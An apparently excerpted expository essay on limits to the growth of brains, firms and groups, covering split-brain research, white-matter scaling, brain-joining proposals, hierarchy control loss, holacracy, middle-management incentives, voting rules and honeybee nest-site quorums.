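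Surgeons treating people with severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others found that when they flashed a word on the left, a patient might report seeing nothing, yet could pick out the object it named with the left hand. In a later experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, a false explanation produced by his left hemisphere for a choice his right hemisphere had made.

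Many readers took such results to show that a split-brain patient has two minds. Yaïr Pinto and colleagues challenged this in 2017 with two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in view, but could not compare two shapes on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. Critics can reply that the hemispheres still share deeper brain structures and a body, so one may pick up cues from the other. Two patients are also too few to settle the question. On either view, cutting about 200 million fibres removes some kinds of cooperation and leaves others, which suggests that being one mind may come in degrees.

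### What stops a brain from growing

The skull is the obvious limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Energy is another limit, since the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy it spends at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*.

Distance is a subtler problem. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and a larger brain needs longer ones. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* points out that signals between distant regions must therefore take longer unless the axons thicken in proportion, which they do not seem to do. Thickening them is expensive. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, as Scientific American reports. On that figure, an axon twice as long would have to be four times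 as wide to deliver its signal in the same time, and it would fill 32 times the volume. (Axons with a fatty insulating sheath gain more speed from extra width, so for them the factor is nearer eight.)

The long axons make up the brain's white matter, while the grey matter contains the cell bodies. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that white matter grows proportionally faster than grey as brains get larger. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species of mammal and found that white matter in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, scales as grey matter to the power of 1.28. A neocortex with twice the grey matter therefore has about 2.4 times the white matter.

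It is tempting to restate this as wiring that outgrows the number of neurons, but grey matter and neurons are different things to count. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, compared white matter with the number of neurons in the cortex:

| Group | Exponent | 95% interval | White matter when neurons double |
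|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents (5 species) | 2.01 | 1.88–2.14 | about 4 times |
| Primates and a tree shrew (10 species) | 1.08 | 0.84–1.32 | about 2.1 times |

In rodents, white matter clearly grows faster than the number of neurons, but in primates the interval includes 1, so white matter may only keep pace. The capybara, a very large rodent, has about 153 million cortical neurons in one hemisphere, and the marmoset, a small monkey, has about 120 million, yet the capybara has more than five times as much white matter. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues attribute the difference to fibre thickness and the share of neurons that send a fibre through the white matter. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* also rejects a single scaling law for all mammals. The 2013 comparison did not include the human brain, and a trend across species cannot show what would happen if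 one brain grew.

Larger brains limit the problem by grouping neurons into closely connected modules with relatively few long-distance links, much as companies use departments. Any system with many interacting parts faces this problem as it grows, so the wiring figures don't explain why a brain in particular should not take new members.

### New tissue and old connections

If the skull had room and a surgeon could add a healthy block of cortex, the rest of the brain would have no learned connections to it. The mice that had never trained on the stripes had all the regions they needed, but their frontal cortex still made little use of the visual signals. A region contributes through its connections, whose meanings are learned and differ from one brain to another. A new baker understands "flour" on the first morning because the bakers already share a language, but signals from one person's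 visual cortex have no shared meaning that another person's brain could use.

New tissue can learn, however, at least in rats. In 2022 Omer Revah and colleagues transplanted small pieces of human cortex, grown from stem cells, into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew, and some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. After training, stimulating the tissue with light could make a rat lick for water. A year later Dennis Jgamadze and colleagues reported that similar transplants in adult rats with damaged visual cortex responded to flashes of light within about three months. These experiments show that some brains can incorporate foreign tissue. But the tissue arrived without any knowledge, so the rats gained neurons to train rather than a new member that already knew something.

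A brain also has to keep working while it changes. In *Learning a Hierarchy*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky suggests leaving the old system as it is and building the new version as a detour around it. The new version takes control only once it can do everything vital that the old one did, and the brain can then cut some of the old connections. Minsky adds that neurons cannot always move aside to make room, so new layers may have to be built elsewhere and connected through long bundles of fibres. He thought this might explain why such bundles take up so much of the brain.

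He offered this as a design and had no recordings to support it. It shows that growth without a shutdown is possible in principle, but this requires running two systems for a while and having spare capacity, which an adult brain has less of. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of people who lose colour vision after damage to one visual area. An adult's other areas have already specialised and cannot take over, although a young child's probably could.

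### Learning, tools and extra limbs

People still add to their abilities all the time. Someone who learns Portuguese can do work that a company might hire a translator to do. But learning changes the existing parts of the brain and does not add another mind, so it is more like training a current employee than hiring a new one.

Writing is an easier way to extend a brain. Learning to read takes a child years and alters the visual cortex, but after that the child can use any book, and later books require no more rewiring than earlier ones. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if that person relies on it as others rely on memory. Whether or not the notebook counts as part of the mind, reading works as a standard interface through which a brain can easily extend itself and use the work of other minds without joining them.

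People can learn to use an extra body part surprisingly easily. Paulina Kieliba and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people a robotic extra thumb, worn on the hand and controlled by pressing with the toes. After five days' training, they could use it for tasks such as carrying several glasses at once. Brain scans showed that the patterns of activity for their natural fingers had become more alike. The thumb has no aims of its own, so it is only a tool.

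Brain-computer interfaces connect more directly. Sotala and Valpola mention an implant with 96 electrodes that let a person control a robotic hand by thought, and cochlear implants that let many deaf people follow speech with 16 to 22 electrodes. Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. An electrode is not equivalent to an axon, but the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million axons, roughly 200,000 times the number of electrodes in the Neuralink implant.

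Researchers have also connected people's brains to each other. In BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang and colleagues described in 2019, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether a falling block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and a magnetic pulse sent it to a third person, who either saw a flash of light or did not. Five groups of three made the right move about 81% of the time. The channel carried only one yes or no at a time.

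### Joining two minds

Sotala and Valpola imagine a much thicker connection, with at least millions of links joining two brains, like a split-brain operation in reverse. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a parallel between their subjects that neither would have thought to mention. The parallel would be hard to find in conversation, because each would have to know what was worth explaining.

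They expect directly connected brains to form one mind with a single focus of attention, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to grow a brain this way. The merger would pool two people's knowledge but lose one of their two streams of thought. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, speculates that brains produce a single stream of decisions because an animal cannot walk in two directions at once. A company that hires a physicist, by contrast, gains her attention as well as her knowledge, and it can have her and the economist work on different problems at the same time.

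To avoid the loss, Sotala and Valpola suggest an exocortex, an artificial extension that would gradually become part of each person's brain and then connect to other people's. They treat adding more electrodes as a matter of improving existing techniques, which seems optimistic. Their argument depends on most of the cortex using variations of one learning method, and they offer some good evidence for this. For instance, when surgeons redirected signals from animals' eyes to the hearing cortex, that cortex developed visual representations. But the animals were young, and the signals came from their own eyes. Two adults would each have decades of private connections, and nobody knows how long their brains would take to make sense of each other's, or whether they could.

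The closest thing to a natural test is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue links their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees, tastes and feels. Susan Dominus wrote in the New York Times Magazine in 2011 that, in one test, their neurosurgeon covered one girl's eyes and flashed a light at the other, and the covered girl's visual cortex responded. He did not publish the results, and some neuroscientists doubted that the method could rule out other explanations.

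If the reports are broadly right, two minds can share a connection far more intimate than language. The twins have distinct personalities and disagree, so the connection has not made them one person. This may count against the expectation that joined brains merge, or the connection may be too narrow or in the wrong place. Their brains also developed together from before birth, so neither had to adapt to a newly connected brain.

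### A limit of degree

A brain cannot currently add minds. Nobody has joined two separately grown human brains, and no known technique comes close. But nothing known about neurons rules it out in principle. Transplanted tissue can join a rat's circuits, the two hemispheres already work together through a connection that surgeons can cut, and the Hogan twins suggest that two people can share part of a brain.

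How easily a brain can add something new depends on how much learning the connection needs before it is useful. Speech and writing carry little information, but strangers can use them at once because both already know the language. Connections inside a brain carry far more, but only the parts that developed with them can use their signals. A brain can therefore take in a book in an afternoon and learn to use a robotic thumb in days, while a patch of new tissue takes weeks or months to integrate. A fully developed mind would be the hardest thing to connect directly, because it has its own private internal connections. Companies avoid this problem because they never try to connect their members' brains directly.

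## Chain of command: how it grows and what each layer costs

A recruit joins a chain of command through a single link, to a superior. If that superior already directs as many people as she can manage, she makes one of them a supervisor and hands over part of the team. The rest of the company stays the same. A company can repeat this step indefinitely, but each time it has to pay another manager, and some workers end up one step further from the top.

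### Layers and spans

Suppose a company has 10,000 front-line staff and a span of control of ten. It needs 1,000 managers directly above the staff, then 100 above them, then ten, then one. That makes 1,111 managers in four layers. An instruction from the top goes through four handovers to reach the front line. If 90% of its intent survives each handover, about 66% arrives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

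A company with 100,000 front-line staff would need 11,111 managers, still about one for every nine workers. The managers' share of the wage bill barely changes either, provided pay rises less steeply from layer to layer than the number of managers falls. The economist Martin Beckmann used this kind of reasoning in 1960 to argue that administrative costs cannot limit the size of a firm. But the larger company has a fifth handover, so only 59% of the instruction's intent arrives.

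Wider spans remove handovers, though each subordinate then gets less of the manager's time. For 10,000 front-line staff, the figures are as follows.

| Span | Managers | Handovers | Intent arriving if 90% survives each handover | Survival per handover needed for 66% to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,501 | 6 | 53% | 93% |
| 10 | 1,111 | 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 22 | 477 | 3 | 73% | 87% |
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 81% | 81% |

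Giving each manager 22 subordinates instead of ten cuts the number of managers by more than half. It also gets more of each instruction to the bottom of the hierarchy, as long as more than 87% survives each handover. Managers with a hundred subordinates could be far vaguer with each of them and still get as much of the instruction through overall.

*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions and concludes that spans should widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy. Most managers are in the lowest layer, so wider spans save the most wages there. If only speed matters, the best span is the same at every level.

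### Departments as rooms

A new branch in a hierarchy adds little coordination work only if its tasks have little to do with everyone else's. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly between subsystems. He illustrated this with heat in a building that has perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

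Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has two at 0 and 4. After a few hours, the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 2. Days later, both are at about 11. Simon generalised from such systems that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In this example, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the long-run changes.

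Simon thought that the boundaries between a company's departments work much like the walls between rooms, because most employees deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates. If he is right, a company can open a new department without telling the others much about it. When a bread company opens a new bakery, for example, the sales office needs to know how many loaves it can deliver, but not who works the ovens.

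A company can take in another company whole. Simon tentatively suggested that empires grow in the same way. Alexander the Great inherited Macedonia as a working state and combined it with Persia, another working state. He had much more trouble on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where he found no large stable states to add. When he died, his empire broke up into some of the large pieces that had gone into it.

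Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, although he thought that such systems are common in nature. He also noted an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry. A company's payroll or computer department may be a similar exception, since a failure there can stop everyone's work.

Paul Cilliers doubted that weak connections can safely be ignored, and *Simon on complexity* (2013) gives a reason to agree. When effects in a system are not proportional to causes, a small difference in one place can lead to a large one elsewhere. For example, a bakery's cake and bread departments might share only a sieve, yet a trace of nuts on it could close the whole bakery. A manager who judged the connection by how often the departments speak would miss this risk.

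### Instructions that fade on the way down

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that intent lost between layers eventually makes a firm unprofitable. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had passed stories and pictures along lines of people, each reproducing the previous person's version. In one series, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. Participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

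In Williamson's account, a new layer weakens control because information and instructions are relayed one more time and the top executive has to divide the same limited attention among more activities. He called the combined effect control loss, and held that it would occur even if every subordinate wanted exactly what the superior wanted.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version of the model. Every manager has the same span, *s*. A constant fraction of the superior's intentions, α, survives each handover. Pay rises by a constant factor, β, with each step up. A firm with *k* handovers has *s* to the power of *k* front-line workers, and its output is worth:

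output = P × (αs)^k

Here P is the value of what one worker would produce under perfect direction, minus the cost of materials. Suppose P is twice the front-line wage, α is 0.9, the span is ten and pay rises by half with each layer. The table gives amounts of money as multiples of the front-line wage.

| Handovers | Front-line workers | Output | Total wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
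| 4 | 10,000 | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

Each extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten but the output by only nine. This firm is most profitable with 10,000 front-line workers, and with a million it loses money. However, the result is extremely sensitive to α. If 95% of the intent survives each handover instead of 90%, the most profitable size rises to ten billion front-line workers, more than the world's population. The model therefore gives a reason why a limit on firm size might exist, but it is nearly useless for estimating that limit.

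It also leaves α unexplained. Mookherjee describes much of the later research as an attempt to derive control loss from people's incentives, and judges that it has not fully succeeded. In an early attempt, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) treated managers as supervisors who catch people shirking. An owner with too many workers to watch can hire supervisors and watch the supervisors instead. They found that adding layers need not limit the firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being watched.

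Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject this result, arguing that it depends on strong extra assumptions. Still, the result addresses a different problem from Williamson's, because a supervisor can discourage people from shirking without noticing that everybody, including the supervisor, has misunderstood the order.

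A better objection to Williamson is that companies do not have to work like Bartlett's line of people, who never saw the original. A chief executive can send all 10,000 workers the same written instruction, which needs one handover instead of four, and a worker can ring head office to check it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that monitoring cannot restore lost content, because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original, but this does not apply when somebody can compare the copy with the original. Written instructions also lose something, since people have to interpret them, and a message addressed to 10,000 people cannot say much about any one person's job.

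Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a boss and an honest, obedient worker. The boss needs good information to ask good questions, so a small misunderstanding leads to a worse question, a worse answer and then a worse order. Control collapsed suddenly and never recovered in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each. It collapsed in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer.

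They report that no collapse occurred in an earlier version of the model, where the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of questions. It appeared after they made poor questions do disproportionate damage, by raising question quality to the power of 1.2. Experiments gave them some grounds for the change, since people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. But nobody measured the 1.2 in a company, and a real boss whose orders kept going wrong would probably visit the shop floor to find out why.

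### How long the reports take

A large company takes time to combine its information, even if nobody misunderstands anything. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity. He measured efficiency by the number of processors and the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

If adding one figure takes a minute, one person needs 100 minutes to total the sales of a company's 100 shops. If ten clerks each add ten figures and a chief adds the ten subtotals, the job takes eleven people and 20 minutes. For 10,000 shops, the same method takes 1,111 people and 40 minutes. Each tenfold increase in the number of shops adds only ten minutes, but the delay keeps growing as the company does.

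The chief spends the first ten minutes waiting. Ten people could instead total ten figures each and then combine their subtotals in pairs, which would take 14 minutes. This arrangement is the fastest, but it is less tidy than most organisation charts, because the person who finishes the sum receives subtotals covering 10, 20, 40 and 20 shops from four colleagues. Economists call it skip-level reporting when people who have combined very different amounts of information report to the same person.

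Sums are unusually easy to divide because the answer does not depend on how the figures are grouped. Many decisions are harder to divide, and the world can change before the answer arrives. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) identifies two informational advantages of size. A large organisation can spread different risks, and it can share information and costs. But the delay in processing crowds out recent information, so a head office that is still adding up last week's bread sales, for example, cannot use this morning's.

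Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that hierarchies can grow larger if lower offices make some decisions themselves. Their size is still limited, because eventually the top office costs more than its information processing is worth. The best hierarchy is smaller when conditions change faster, so a chain of command that suits a cement company might be far too long for a fashion company.

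### Sending only the hard cases up

Luis Garicano, another economist, assumes in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) that it is costly to acquire knowledge and to find the person who has the right knowledge. Production workers therefore learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialised problem solvers. Rare problems may go up through several layers of these specialists.

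The company with 10,000 front-line staff shows how much work this can save. Suppose each of them meets ten problems a day, can solve nine and passes on the tenth. Each of the 1,000 managers above them then also gets ten problems a day. If those managers and the layers above them also solve nine out of ten, everyone in the company handles ten problems a day, and only ten of the 100,000 daily problems reach the top. A new front-line worker adds ten problems a day to the company's load but on average only one to her superior's.

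Williamson and Garicano disagree about the role of the people at the top. In Williamson's model, they have the plan and the layers below carry it out, so everything the company produces depends on a message passed down through every layer. In Garicano's model, the front line does most of the work without asking anyone, and the top handles the problems nobody else can solve.

The same 10% loss therefore has very different effects. In Williamson's model, four handovers cost the company 34% of its intended output. Now suppose that a tenth of the problems in Garicano's company get lost whenever somebody passes them up. About 90% of problems never go up at all, so the company loses only about 1.1% of the total. (A full comparison would also count answers that get garbled on the way down.)

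Williamson's reasoning implies that when a company removes a layer, instructions reach the front line with less distortion, whereas Garicano's implies that the company loses a group of specialists. Either the workers must then learn more or the people above them must answer easier questions.

Garicano's arrangement also gives the top much less control. An expert who answers ten difficult questions a day doesn't need authority over anyone, and may not know how the company handled the other 99,990 problems. A real chief executive usually does some expert problem-solving and some directing of other people. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) starts from owners who have ultimate authority over every decision but too little time to use it, so they delegate to subordinates, who also run out of time and delegate further. Some of these people coordinate and others specialise.

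### What happens when firms add or remove layers

French firms offer some support for Garicano. In *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015), Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg sorted the employees of French manufacturing firms into layers by occupation and compared the firms from year to year. Firms that grew substantially tended to add a layer, and average pay in their existing layers then fell. Firms that grew a little without adding a layer paid more in every layer.

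These pay changes are what Garicano's model implies if pay reflects knowledge. Workers who gain a specialist to ask can know less, while workers in a firm that grows without adding a layer have to know more. But pay can fall for simpler reasons, such as a growing firm hiring younger people. The researchers also inferred layers from job categories and could not see who reported to whom.

Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated the benefit of hierarchy for American lawyers. No law firm had run with and without hierarchy side by side, so they used a model fitted to data to compare the existing arrangement, in which lawyers at different levels of an office specialise in different problems, with one in which they do not. They estimated that hierarchy raised production by at least 30%. It also made earnings less equal, with a lawyer at the 95th percentile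 earning 4.8 times as much as the median lawyer instead of 3.7 times. Garicano and Hubbard call these effects substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers face varied problems that usually need customised solutions.

Some evidence also suggests that large size is a burden. Tellusant's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* summarises a doctoral thesis by Staffan Canbäck, who analysed the 784 largest American manufacturers in 1998. He found that the disadvantages of size hurt growth more than profitability. This fits Williamson's view that control becomes harder as a firm grows, but large firms may also grow slowly because they already sell to most of their possible customers.

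Many large firms have cut layers near the top. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, examined job descriptions and reporting lines in more than 300 large American companies between 1986 and the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* looked for a cause using trade liberalisation, and found that firms became flatter when they faced more competition.

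Companies under pressure evidently thought some of their layers were not worth keeping. It is less clear whether their chief executives gave up any power. A chief executive who removes the managers between herself and the division heads may trust those heads with more decisions, or she may want to watch them more closely.

### Companies that abolished managers

*How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (Garvin, 2013) describes how Google got rid of its engineering managers in 2002. The experiment lasted only a few months, because too many people went straight to Larry Page, one of the founders, with the questions about expenses and personal conflicts that their managers used to answer.

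Holacracy is a more elaborate attempt. Brian Robertson developed it at Ternary Software, a Pennsylvania company, and named it in 2007. It replaces job descriptions with roles, and one person may fill several. Roles belong to teams called circles, which meet to change their own roles and rules. Someone in a role can take any action the role needs, unless a rule forbids it or it involves spending the company's assets.

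The circles still form a hierarchy. A broader circle sets the purpose of each circle inside it, and two people attend the meetings of both to keep the two circles aligned. Critics such as the management writer Steve Denning have argued that broader circles still pass decisions down to the circles inside them. Robertson's business partner Olivier Compagne replied that Denning had misunderstood the system. Judging by its rules, holacracy is best described as a hybrid, because it limits what a superior can order but keeps layers of purpose and accountability.

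Zappos, an online shoe retailer owned by Amazon, became the best-known company to adopt holacracy. In 2015 it offered severance pay to employees who did not want to work this way. About 14% left, rising to 18% by January 2016. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the Holacracy Hype*, reported that the average Zappos employee had 7.4 roles and more than 25 responsibilities. Quartz reported in 2020 that Zappos had backed away from much of the system.

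The departures are weak evidence that holacracy failed. Zappos wanted to keep only employees who believed in it and paid the others to leave, so some may have left for the money. The number of roles is more informative because it shows that people still had to decide who did what and change it when necessary. Managers used to do this work, and now everyone had to keep track of it.

The publishing platform Medium used holacracy for several years and dropped it in 2016. Its head of operations, Andy Doyle, said that large projects involving several functions were slow to agree on and could be divisive. He also thought that detailed written responsibilities had made people less willing to act on their own initiative. Neither company can be compared with a similar one that kept its managers, so it is impossible to say how much of this holacracy caused.

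*The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (Saerom Lee, 2022) compared a large sample of new video game developers. Flatter companies did better creatively but worse commercially. Lee's explanation is that managers without layers below them have too many people to direct, and that their subordinates drift into power struggles and aimless exploration. The founders chose their own structures, so other differences between the companies may account for part of the result. Still, the result fits what happened at Google and Medium, where coming up with ideas was less of a problem than getting many people to finish the same thing.

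### Looking good to the boss

Long chains of command can garble messages and slow reports even when everyone is honest, and they may also encourage dishonesty. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations. He reported that their careers depended heavily on pleasing their superiors and appearing to be the right sort of person, and that an ambitious manager could move on before the consequences of a bad decision became visible.

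Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on rationality and AI, developed this into a general argument in a series of essays in 2019 and 2020. Anyone can taste a baker's bread, and an owner can look at the profits. A manager who has managers both above and below is much harder to judge. The superior sees mainly reports and meetings, so working on these helps the manager's career more than improving the bread does. People who care only about appearances have an advantage over those who divide their effort between appearances and the bread. Once promoted, they tend to reward others like themselves.

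The number of such positions depends on the number of layers. A company with 100 workers and a span of ten has eleven managers, none of them in this position. The company with 10,000 workers has 110 such managers, the ten immediately below the top and the hundred below those. Everything the top person learns from the front line by the normal channels has to go through two of them. The economist Kenneth Boulding had a similar worry in 1966, that leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds" (quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn).

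Defenders of middle managers, including some who have done the job, reply that somebody has to settle disputes between teams. Production may want a product to be blue because blue is easier to make, while marketing wants it red because red sells and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks better. None of these teams can weigh all three considerations, and the chief executive has more important things to do. Whatever a middle manager decides, at least two teams will probably think the manager is incompetent, so complaints from the front line are poor evidence that a manager is useless.

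They also warn chief executives against trying to do without middle managers. Someone who started out making the product often has strong views on how to make it, which may be years out of date. Open-source projects avoid much of the struggle for promotion, but they often lack money and still need some management when they become large.

Another answer is to measure results. Data from 78 department store companies suggest that firms rely more on measures of output as they grow. Superiors can then judge subordinates on more than their manner, though managers can learn to improve the figures without improving the work.

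*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) gives some evidence against the view that appearances decide everything. It used records of sales workers at 131 firms and found that the firms gave great weight to how much people sold when choosing managers, even though other information they had better predicted who would manage well. But sales are among the easiest kinds of work to measure, and these workers were competing for their first management job, where Mowshowitz's argument applies least.

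## Consensus and compromise: deciding without a commander

A group without superiors has no one to flatter and no layers of hierarchy where instructions can get lost, but its members still have to reach a decision together. Each new member adds another person who can object if the group decides by consensus, or another set of preferences to weigh against everyone else's if it decides by compromise.

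### Unanimity in a growing group

Suppose each member of a group independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.95. The chance that all *n* members accept it is 0.95 to the power of *n*, which is about 60% for ten members and 8% for fifty. For fifty members to have a 60% chance, each would have to accept with probability of about 0.99. Under a slightly looser rule, the chance that the proposal passes rises as the group grows.

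| Members | Chance that all accept | Chance that at least 90% accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 91% |
| 50 | 8% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

In a large group, about 5% of members usually object, so the share rarely exceeds 10%. But in a group of a hundred, 5% is five people, and under unanimity any one of them can block the proposal.

Real members are not independent. If fifty bakers all judge a flour by the same test loaf, they may accept or reject it together, and the size of the group matters much less. Members can also change a proposal in a meeting to meet an objection, as the bakery could after hearing about the two-hour wait at the cheap mill. But members who know they can block a decision may object to get something for themselves, which the calculation leaves out.

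### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice of rule in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers a person who has to choose a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. As more people have to consent, the others become less likely to make decisions that harm him, and under unanimity they cannot. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort. The best rule is the one with the lowest expected total of harm, time and effort.

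Some invented figures for the bakery of twelve show how this works.

| Consents needed | Cost of being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| 7 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| 12 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Of these rules, requiring seven consents has the lowest total cost. If the decision were about cutting people's pay, being overruled might cost four times as much. The totals would then be 400, 225, 115, 72 and 120, so the bakery should require ten consents. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that a society should use different rules for different decisions, and that people will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property.

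The first row describes a rule under which any member can commit the whole group, which is different from having a boss. In a town with this rule, each resident could order repairs to his own street at everyone's expense, and the streets would be repaired far too often. Buchanan and Tullock think the average taxpayer would do better with one commissioner in charge of all the roads.

The cost of deciding rises steeply near unanimity because people can hold out for a better deal. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock use algebra to compare a group that must agree unanimously with a larger group in which the same number of people can decide. If that number is seven, seven people have to agree in both cases, but in the larger group others can replace anyone who asks for too much. Some American towns let landowners build something that the local plan forbids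 if no more than 20% of the neighbouring owners object. Getting 80% to consent is much easier than getting everyone to, partly because no single neighbour can demand a high price for agreeing.

A group can grow much more easily under majority rule than under unanimity. Each new member is another person who could block a unanimous decision, but under majority rule their vote can also replace that of someone who holds out.

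A group would spend the least time and effort on decisions if one person made them all. Buchanan and Tullock add that there would be little reason not to do this if everyone pursued a common good that was easy to identify. Their case for voting therefore depends on members having different interests. Bees in a swarm largely share an interest in finding a good home, yet no bee decides for the others.

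### How honeybees choose a nest

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, up to 10,000 bees, and they settle in a cluster on a branch. Several hundred scouts then look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate where the hollow is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too.

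In the 1950s, the zoologist Martin Lindauer saw scout bees' dances narrow from many nest sites to one, after which the swarm flew there. Two of his 19 swarms took off without this apparent consensus, while scouts were still dancing for two different sites. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested whether scouts wait for the dancers to agree or for a quorum, meaning a sufficient number of scouts at one site. They took four swarms to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, and set up two nest boxes. The island has few trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They listened for piping, a vibration scouts make to prompt the other bees to warm up their flight muscles.

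Piping consistently began once at least 10 to 15 bees had gathered at one of the boxes. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to begin. In one swarm, it began twice while the dances were almost evenly divided between the two boxes.

Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described a more direct test in American Scientist in 2006. They put five identical boxes side by side, so the scouts interested in that location spread out and took longer to form a crowd at any one box. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when the same swarms had only one box. Delaying the crowd also delayed the departure, which is good evidence for a quorum.

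Swarms also choose well. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered them one high-quality box with 40 litres of space and four acceptable ones with 15 litres each. The swarms chose the best box in four out of five trials. Choosing at random would produce a result at least this good less than 1% of the time. Scouts never found the best box first, so the swarms were not just accepting the first adequate home.

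A scout returning from an excellent site may make 100 or more circuits in her first dance, and scouts dance less for a mediocre one. *The neglected bee trees* explains that individual bees stop dancing after a while however good the site is, so a site keeps its support only if new scouts inspect it and approve. Scouts can also give stop signals to bees dancing for a rival site. A bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model that combines these effects:

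dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − αᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of bees committed to site i, and xᵤ is the uncommitted share. The four terms represent bees that discover the site for themselves, bees recruited by others, bees that lose interest, and bees that abandon the site after receiving stop signals from supporters of rival sites. Recruitment depends on how many supporters a site already has, so a small lead can grow quickly. Stop signals then reduce support for the other sites, making it less likely that two sites will both reach a quorum.

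A quorum avoids the difficulty of reaching unanimity because not every scout has to approve the site. It still requires a good deal of support. Scouts spend most of their time back at the cluster, so 15 at a box at one time means that about 150 are visiting it. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* notes that a quorum also improves accuracy, because requiring several individuals to judge an option separately helps to filter out individual errors. In principle, a group can grow without raising its quorum. It is less clear whether bees do this, because the swarms in the 2003 experiment were all about the same size.

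People would find a quorum rule harder to use than bees do. If any five of the bakery's twelve staff could commit it to buying from a mill, they could overrule the other seven, and two groups of five could order from different mills on the same morning. Bees lose little by being overruled, since they will all live in the same nest. They also usually take an hour or more to warm up, which gives the remaining dancers time to agree before the swarm flies.

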